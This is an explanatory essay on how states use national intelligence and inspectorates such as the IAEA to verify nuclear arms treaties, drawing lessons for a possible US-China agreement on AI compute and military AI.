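# National intelligence as evidence of treaty compliance, and its unequal distribution among states

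## What is national intelligence as evidence about an agreement?

National intelligence is information that a state gathers with its own services, openly or secretly, without relying on what the other side declares. Among other purposes, governments use it to check whether other governments keep their agreements, especially those that limit weapons. A party to such a treaty may gain by cheating and may lose badly if someone else cheats, so few governments will sign one unless they expect to find out whether the others comply.

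Some treaties also set up an inspectorate, an international body that checks compliance on behalf of all parties. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate has no spies, so it relies partly on intelligence that member states choose to share. Few states have the satellites, listening posts and hackers to supply much of it. The rest have to trust the inspectorate or an ally, or go without evidence of whether others are complying.

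No international agreement on artificial intelligence includes verification. The evidence on whether such an agreement would favour the states that already collect the most intelligence therefore consists of proposals, technical estimates and the record of arms control.

### From a sign to a verdict

People often use "verification" for the whole process from suspicion to accusation, which can be divided into three steps. Monitoring is collecting signs, such as a photograph, an intercepted call or a tremor. Verification is comparing those signs with what the agreement obliges a party to do. The last step, judging compliance, is political. A government decides whether a mismatch amounts to a breach, how much the breach matters, and whether to say so in public.

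A false alarm from 1997 shows the difference between monitoring, verification and judging compliance. In August of that year, seismometers recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its main nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, and US officials at first suspected a hidden test. Monitoring had produced a signal of magnitude 3.3, which would have matched an unmuffled explosion of less than 100 tons of TNT. Verification meant determining whether the event was an explosion. Analysts using the treaty's own sensor network placed it offshore, under the Kara Sea, and identified it as an earthquake, so there was no breach to judge.

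The comparison in the middle step needs a definite rule, preferably one that the available instruments can check. In 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, proposed banning only those nuclear explosions large enough for seismometers to detect and accepting that smaller ones would continue. The later test-ban treaty forbids explosions of any size, and its supporters and critics have argued ever since about how large a test the sensors could miss.

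A government that is certain of a violation may still keep quiet, because it wants something else from the violator or wants to protect its sources and methods, the people and techniques behind a piece of intelligence. If it publishes an intercepted call, for example, the callers will stop using that line. But if it makes an accusation without publishing the evidence, others will reasonably want corroboration, meaning supporting evidence that does not depend on the original source.

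### How states collect it

Imagery from satellites and aircraft shows what is in the open. An analyst can count missile silos and bombers, or watch a building go up, but cannot see what happens inside it. American analysts in the Cold War partly overcame this limit by learning how the Soviet Union crated its missiles and aircraft for shipment by sea, so they could often identify the cargo from its crate. But they could not use photographs to count the warheads inside a missile.

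Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. It can reveal plans and dates, as well as technical measurements. During a test flight, a missile radios data back to its makers, and an eavesdropper who can read the data can work out how heavy a payload the missile lifts. A target can prevent much of this by encrypting its signals or not transmitting, and an overheard remark may be a boast or a mistake.

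Physical measurement covers seismic waves, heat, flashes of light and radioactive particles in the air. These traces are hard to fake and can identify an event precisely. For instance, an atmospheric nuclear explosion gives off a double flash, milliseconds apart, that satellites can detect. But measurements provide little evidence of who ordered something or why, and sensors miss signals below their detection limit.

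Human sources (agents, defectors, disgruntled insiders) can hand over documents and explain the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above. They may also be wrong, out of date or lying for money, and outsiders usually cannot question them.

Cyber intelligence comes from entering or observing another party's computer systems. It can produce designs, logs and internal messages in bulk. But a copied file carries little proof of where it came from, and a service that can read a file on someone else's network may also be able to alter it, which weakens the file as evidence. Disclosing the intelligence also usually ends the access.

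Intelligence agencies use public sources as well as secret collection. Anyone with enough staff can study trade records, company filings, job advertisements and commercial satellite images, but an agency that can compare them with its own intercepts learns more from them.

In practice, states use one collection method to direct another, so a state with one good collection system learns much less than half of what a state with two learns. When France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific in 1968 and 1970, the US National Security Agency typically learned from intercepts that a test would soon take place. Specially equipped tanker aircraft then flew to the area, where one system measured the electromagnetic pulse of the explosion and another photographed the cloud to gauge its density. The United States needed the intercepts to time the flights, but would have learned little about the bomb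 from the intercepts alone.

Arms treaties use the term national technical means (NTM) for a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites, radars and seismometers. The term first appeared in the US-Soviet agreements of 1972, which protected these systems from interference but did not list them, partly because the US government thought public discussion of spy satellites would disturb the Soviet government. The term does not ordinarily cover agents or breaking into computers, so a good deal of national intelligence falls outside what states have agreed to tolerate in arms treaties.

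### Declared and undeclared activity

An activity is declared if a state has reported it under an agreement, and undeclared if it has not. Most of an inspectorate's routine work is checking whether declarations are correct. For example, a state tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to weigh and count the material, review footage from their cameras, and compare the results with the state's records.

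Checking whether a declaration is complete is much harder, because it means looking for places and activities that the state has not listed. A declaration tells inspectors which sites to visit, but a hidden workshop could be anywhere in the country. A state can also misuse a site that it has declared. Iraq ran a secret uranium-enrichment programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared.

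Inspectorates and national intelligence agencies are usually seen as having complementary roles. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for this view in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014). States regard inspectorates as legitimate and so let them in. Inspectors can then verify declared activities on site and confirm or disprove allegations of secret cheating. National agencies are more flexible and better at finding the preliminary evidence of a hidden site that can direct inspectors to it. For the two to work together, the agencies have to share what they find.

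Acton held that arms control agreements generally permit states to share intelligence with inspectorates, and that the practice had become more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran but remained controversial. An intelligence agency that shares information may expose its sources and methods. An inspectorate that follows a false lead, or seems to take instructions from one member, may lose the reputation for neutrality that helps its inspectors gain access. Acton nonetheless judged sharing critical to effective verification. The fullest test of this view came four years later, when Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive and the IAEA had to decide what to do with it.

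The argument is persuasive about hidden sites. But if the first sign usually comes from a national agency, states with capable agencies have a large influence on which countries come under suspicion. The arrangement does not oblige them to report on friendly states. An inspectorate can reject a bad lead, but it cannot easily investigate a site that nobody has told it about.

### What an agreement on AI might limit

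An AI agreement would need something to count, and the usual candidates are the chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the training runs. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is a domestic law and not a treaty between rivals, uses 10²⁵. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, comparing their performance with that of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that peak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or roughly 2,900 H100s working for 100 days. Twice as many chips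 would finish in about half the time, so a limit on chips is not equivalent to a limit on training. A treaty would also have to specify how to compare chips, because Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and so counts as one H100-equivalent if only speed is measured and as more than one if memory is included.

### Where US-Chinese diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit any of these things. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out US export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called these discussions the first dialogue on AI within the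 two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Both sides announced the dialogue and the channel, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, while Beijing called it AI in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have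 to tell the other.

The dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and are not arms control, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. She classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, particularly since neither arrangement defines an incident. Without a definition, a government that stays silent about an incident has broken no rule, and the other side's intelligence, however good, cannot show a breach.

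The two governments also disagree about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in remarks quoted by Stan that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry said two days after the agreement that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An AI inspectorate would presumably need both governments' consent.

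Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows that his wording varied within the interview. At one point the pledge covered "any military decisions", and at another it covered only the launching of a "major military operation". He described no declaration, inspection or exchange of data by which either country could check the other. A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be hard to check in any case, because whether an officer really decides or merely approves what a machine proposes depends on software and procedure inside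 a command system. Satellite pictures would not reveal that, so each country would have to rely on intercepts, agents and cyber intelligence.

Before the dialogue session due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda does not include verification. It is unclear whether the session took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay published on 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, still carried a note that the next dialogue was set for that month.

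## How do two-party arms treaties rely on each side's own intelligence?

The first US-Soviet agreements to limit strategic nuclear forces stated how each government would check on the other, which the Shenzhen pledge on military AI did not. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two of them in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement, from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Soviet governments had long treated inspection as a licence to spy, and by 1972 each side could photograph the other's missile fields from orbit.

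### The bargain of 1972

In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each party undertakes to check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in keeping with international law. Each also undertakes not to interfere with the other party's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same undertakings but qualifies the ban on concealment, which "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Later treaties and a draft treaty on AI repeat much of this wording.

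The reference to international law excludes many ways of gathering intelligence. A U-2 spy plane over Siberia violated Soviet airspace, but a satellite passing over the same spot was legal because no state owns orbit. The ban on interference covers acts such as jamming or shooting down a satellite. The ban on concealment allows existing practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, but a government could not start covering its missile silos to hide them from cameras.

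The negotiators based the limits on what the cameras could show. The Interim Agreement counted silos and submarine launch tubes, not missiles or warheads. A silo takes many months to dig. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, uses silo-based missiles as an example of a technology that outsiders can monitor fairly easily, because the sites are large, fixed and hard to mistake for civilian industry. But the limits missed much of what mattered. A missile with several warheads counted the same as a missile with one, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the 1970s without breaking the freeze.

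The two sides raised doubts about compliance in private meetings of a Standing Consultative Commission. In one early case, Soviet delegates objected that large shelters the US Air Force had put over its Minuteman missile silos during building work hid the silos from satellites. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather off the concrete, but in 1977 they cut the size of the shelters by about half. Both sides had their own photographs, and neither had to publish them to settle the matter.

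### What later treaties added

Later agreements limited things that photographs could not show, such as the number of warheads on a missile. Each side learned some of this by intercepting the other's telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, let each side encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. The United States soon accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. To prove it, American officials would have had to say which channels they needed, and that would have revealed to Soviet engineers which ones American listening posts could receive.

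The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) settled most of this argument. With few exceptions, it required each side to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required only recordings from at most five launches a year, and the launching side chose which ones. Its limits did not depend on how much a missile could lift, so the recordings served more to show openness than to detect violations.

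The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, introduced inspectors. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected each other's bases at short notice and stationed staff at the gates of one missile plant in each country. To aid satellite monitoring, the treaty also required the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at a base for one type of longer-range mobile missile, and display the missiles in the open, within six hours of a request.

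New START combined national technical means with a database of the numbers, types and locations of weapons, notifications of changes, and inspections to confirm the data, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* reports that each side carried out up to 18 inspections a year and sent a complete set of data every six months, with some updates almost daily.

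The methods worked by cross-checking. If Russia notified the United States that a missile had moved from its base to a repair plant, American analysts could compare the notice with satellite photographs from that day. Inspectors who later visited the base could pick another missile, match its serial number to the database and count the covered objects on its front end to check the declared number of warheads. To cheat at a declared base, Russia would have had to keep its false data consistent with all these checks. But inspectors visited only declared facilities, so each government still depended on its own intelligence to find a hidden base.

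New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin formally halted them in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), and each still has its satellites, radars and listening posts. The wider data exchange and the treaty's commission for disputes have ended. The treaty's rule against interfering with the other side's satellites has also ended, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* pointed out.

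Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that US estimates of Russian forces would go from narrow figures to a range of possibilities, and that commanders would probably ask for more weapons as a result. The end of the non-interference rule also gives analysts more reason to suspect an attack if an early-warning satellite stops working.

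Donald Trump declined Putin's offer to keep New START's central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that no treaty caps US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and Russia have much better instruments for monitoring each other than they had in 1972, but they have lost most of the treaty commitments that made those instruments reliable.

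### How large were the Soviet tests?

A state with good instruments can still wrongly accuse another of a violation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, bars underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It has its own version of the clause on national technical means (NTM), and both sides planned to estimate yields mainly from seismic waves. Seismometers around the world could detect an explosion near the limit, so the only uncertainty was its yield.

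Seismologists calculate a magnitude, m_b, from the height of the earliest waves to arrive, then convert it to a yield, Y, using the formula m_b = a + b log₁₀ Y. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and the United States had no such data for Soviet tests. Its formula came from its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it strongly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, warned that ignoring this difference would greatly overestimate Soviet yields.

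The US government classified its own constants, but seismologists have published others. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these for explosions in hard rock or below the water table, with Y in kilotons:

- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For a Soviet test that registers magnitude 6.0, the Nevada constants give log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons, well over twice the limit. The Semipalatinsk constants give log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, which is legal.

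American seismologists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Yet in 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting. The panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

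The published formulas for Nevada and Semipalatinsk differ by 0.40 magnitude units at 150 kilotons. If an analyst corrects for only half of that difference, subtracting 0.20 from the magnitude of a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk before applying the Nevada formula, the estimate is still about 265 kilotons. The actual figures depended on the classified constants, but a lawful test near the limit was likely to look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

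Officials also argued that seismic estimates were too uncertain to verify the treaty. The usual figure for the uncertainty was a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below. A government planning to cheat also could not control whether the error would make its test look smaller or larger.

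Analysts could also reduce random error by combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so two methods that each have a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Averaging does not correct a wrong constant, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. To correct the constant, the Americans needed Soviet explosions of known size.

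The treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have improved measurements of the other side's tests. But the US Senate would not consent to ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data did not arrive until June 1988.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it. Random scatter in the estimates would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit and obeyed it. van der Vink and Paine also argued that the Reagan and Bush administrations had exaggerated the uncertainty to stave off a complete test ban. Their account deserves some caution, since van der Vink had directed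 the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a ban. The technical finding has better support, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had little interest in helping the case for a ban, was among the first to conclude from the statistics that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

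President Reagan preferred to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. The method requires foreigners and their equipment at the test site, so it cannot detect a secret test. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement that day, the United States said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and urged the Soviet Union to accept it for routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

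CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The State Department said the test had complied. It was probably right, because the administration itself put the uncertainty of CORRTEX at a factor of 1.3, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could be measured at anywhere from about 115 to 195. But with the same allowance for error, most of the Soviet tests that the administration had called likely violations would also have been consistent with the limit.

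American scientists measured the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on site and could compare the result with the explosion's seismic record. One explosion could not prove that all the earlier tests were legal, and the US government refused to release the yield even though Moscow had agreed to publication. Outside seismologists were able to make a separate check in 1989, when a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. For the four tests that they could match with recordings from a station in Norway, the seismic measurements agreed with the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification that September, after the two sides negotiated new rules that included on-site measurement.

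### The Krasnoyarsk radar

During the same years, the United States also correctly accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty. In 1983, American analysts studying satellite photographs found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside might help direct defensive missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

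The Soviet government said that the radar would track satellites. An agreed statement attached to the treaty, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, limited the power of large radars but exempted those used to track satellites and other space objects or to serve as national technical means. Photographs showed where the building was and which way it faced, but its purpose had to be inferred. The inference was strong because the radar looked like existing Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for watching most satellites. In 1987 Moscow let members of the US Congress walk around the unfinished site, but the argument continued. In October 1989, after the Soviet government had agreed to dismantle the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty.

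The Reagan administration's reports to Congress listed both the radar and the nuclear tests as examples of Soviet cheating. A foreign government reading them could not easily tell that the radar charge was sound while the charge about the tests relied on an incorrect constant. It could at least judge the radar charge from facts that Washington was willing to make public, namely the radar's location, the direction it faced and the wording of the treaty.

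### The 9M729 missile

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the charge depended entirely on national intelligence. The department did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Cruise missiles are hard to identify in satellite photographs because they travel in canisters on trucks, and the 9M729 also closely resembles a shorter-range missile that the treaty allowed.

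Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, to less than 500 kilometres. Each set of tests could pass as legal, but together they showed a long-range missile that Russia could fire from a truck. This reasoning holds only if both sets involved the same missile, and Coats did not publish the evidence for that, presumably to protect sources and methods.

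Russia said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed a launcher and canister to foreign military attachés. The United States and several of its allies did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. Their objection was reasonable, but the United States had not published evidence that settled the range either.

NATO governments were slow to declare that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At their summit in July 2018 they called a violation the "most plausible assessment", relying partly on Russia's failure to give a credible answer. By December, after seeing more American intelligence, their foreign ministers stated outright that the 9M729 missile broke the treaty. The Dutch government told its parliament that its own services had confirmed the missile's development. Few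 other allies could have done so, and the rest had to decide how far to trust the United States, whose intelligence on Iraqi weapons had been badly wrong in 2003. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Stronger public evidence came only in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

### Why rough parity in collection mattered

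A promise not to interfere with satellites is of little use to a state that has none. If only one of two rivals had reconnaissance satellites, the 1972 clauses would stop the other from attacking those satellites or hiding its missiles from them. The state without satellites would then be helping its enemy choose targets, and it would gain no intelligence in return.

Soviet diplomacy followed this logic. In 1962, when the United States was well ahead in satellite photography, Soviet diplomats at the United Nations proposed a ban on spying from space. They dropped the demand in 1963, after Soviet satellites had begun to bring back pictures. Relations between the two countries also improved that year, so the satellites may not fully explain the change, but the Soviet Union probably would not have signed the NTM clauses without its own satellites.

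The two sides were never equal in every kind of intelligence collection. The United States had better electronics and listening posts in countries bordering the Soviet Union. Soviet analysts had an easier target, because Congress debated weapons budgets in public and American newspapers reported on them. Each government needed enough collection to notice a dangerous violation in time to respond, and to check the other side's allegations. Parity also made retaliation possible, since Washington could blind a Soviet satellite if Moscow blinded an American one.

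A government's tolerance for error also depended on the balance of forces. Daley notes that some arms treaties rest partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few dozen hidden missiles would not have let either win a war, so imperfect counting was good enough. He also argues that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Seismologists chose neither of the numbers proposed in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven.

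### What other states could know

Other states had a stake in these treaties but few ways to check them, and most had only the evidence of compliance that Washington or Moscow chose to release. No third country had reconnaissance satellites in 1972. China recovered its first reconnaissance film from orbit in 1975, and France launched its first military imaging satellite only in 1995. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private, and under New START the two governments published totals but kept most of the detailed database to themselves.

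Seismology was the main exception. Seismic waves from nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk reached instruments in Norway and many other countries, and academic seismologists could repeat the American calculations and publish their objections. The later test-ban monitoring network gives all its member states access to such data. But a university in Norway cannot detect a cruise missile flying over a Russian test range.

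## How does intelligence from member states become evidence at the IAEA?

States that could not monitor the superpowers' treaties themselves did have an inspectorate for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the IAEA. States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT promise not to acquire them, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Safeguards are the agency's accounting of nuclear material and the inspections that support it. A Director General runs the secretariat, the staff who do the technical work, and a Board of Governors from 35 member states makes the political decisions.

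### The legal basis

The IAEA's authority to use intelligence comes from general provisions about information. Under Article VIII of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, members "should" supply whatever information they judge would be helpful, so a government that knows of a hidden reactor abroad has no firm duty to report it. Article VII bars agency staff from taking instructions from any government, including one that has given them intelligence.

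A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state, whether or not the state has declared it, so the agency can follow up a hint of undeclared material. If the secretariat considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which gives access to information or places beyond those inspectors routinely see. The state must consult with the agency at once, but inspectors can enter only if the state agrees. American officials and many specialists treat special inspection as a legal power to force entry. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) calls this a fundamental misunderstanding, and the wording of the agreements supports the paper's view. If the state refuses, the agency's Board can declare that access is essential and urgent, and demand it. If the agency still cannot verify that nuclear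 material has stayed out of weapons, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

Article XII.C of the Statute covers proven breaches. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. A finding needs only a majority of the votes cast for or against, so abstentions do not block it.

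The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the agency's members approved in 1997, widens inspectors' access. A state that adopts it declares more of its nuclear industry, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to any part of a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, using swabs or soil to find traces such as uranium particles. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Syria had not, and Iran had signed one without ratifying it.

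### From an offer to a Board decision

The agency set out its procedure in GOV/2014/41, a paper the Director General sent to the Board in August 2014. For some years, Russian diplomats had complained that safeguards were becoming "intelligence-driven". Hibbs (2012) explained in *Intel Inside* that Moscow feared bad information would give the United States cover to interfere in countries where Russia had allies. Iran's ambassador went further and accused Western governments of using the agency to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries. The secretariat held six technical meetings with member states before issuing the paper. GOV/2014/41 is therefore partly an answer to critics. It describes how the staff are supposed to work, and outsiders cannot fully check that description against the confidential files.

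The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines third-party information as information about one state that another state, an organisation or an individual supplies voluntarily. Some of it concerns trade, such as a refused order for nuclear equipment, and some comes from what the agency calls "national means", which includes satellite photographs and secret documents.

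When a government offers such information, specialists first test whether it is plausible. They assess the source's credibility, check the technical content for errors, and decide whether it concerns anything that safeguards cover. Photographs can be hard to authenticate because, as Hibbs pointed out, governments degrade them before handing them over. The agency has found some third-party information accurate and some "lacking in credibility". In 2003, for instance, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work.

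Information that passes this test goes to a state evaluation group, a team that follows one country. The group compares it with the state's declarations, the results of earlier inspections, scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. In 2014 the agency had contracts with about 20 commercial image suppliers, so it could sometimes check a government's photograph against one it had bought. Only staff who need the information for their work may see it. Staff outside the group review its conclusions.

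If doubts remain, the agency always approaches the accused state first. It may ask for an explanation by letter, then for documents, interviews or a visit. Inspectors who gain access take measurements and collect samples for laboratories to analyse. If a result conflicts with the state's declarations, staff check whether cheating, contamination or a mislabelled sample could explain it. The agency reports that these steps resolve the concern in most cases. If they don't, the Director General reports to the Board, whose members decide whether to demand more cooperation, find non-compliance or wait.

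The IAEA needs the donor state's permission to show its intelligence to the accused state, which may therefore have to answer evidence it has not fully seen. The accused state can fairly object that it cannot rebut a document without a copy, but it can also use that objection as an excuse to say nothing. A donor that restricts access to protect its sources and methods can therefore weaken the investigation it hoped to start.

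GOV/2014/41 and the IAEA's page *Information collection and evaluation* both describe third-party information as "a very small part" of what the agency holds. This is plausible by volume, since states send the agency around 700,000 accounting entries a year. But most entries confirm what the staff already expected, while a single photograph can lead to an investigation. An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs argued that third-party information was the basis for almost all of the Board's findings of non-compliance. That overstates its role in the North Korean case, where the agency's own chemical analysis came first, but the claim is closer to the truth than the small volume of third-party information would suggest.

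### Iraq after 1991

The IAEA had missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and to admit inspectors from the IAEA and a UN Special Commission to any site they named. The United States supplied satellite photographs and information from an Iraqi defector, which suggested that Iraq had calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method soon after the Second World War, and few analysts had expected anyone to revive it.

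In June 1991 American intelligence led inspectors to a convoy of trucks near Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed parts of calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium, on the trucks. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July, and on 18 July the Board found it in non-compliance, the first such finding against any state. In September inspectors in Baghdad seized documents on the design of a bomb. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

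The inspectors' photographs and the captured documents were evidence that governments could judge without trusting the United States. But the inspectors obtained this evidence with powers the agency does not normally have, since a defeated Iraq had no legal right to refuse entry.

The IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the Gulf War also changed the agency's ordinary work. In 1991 the secretariat told the Board that it would use public information and information member states had collected through national means, and it set up a unit to analyse open sources. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

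### North Korea, 1992-93

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990 at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a plant in Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. After Iraq, the agency had far better laboratory support. One inspector recalled in an oral history published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, that the North Koreans had not taken this into account.

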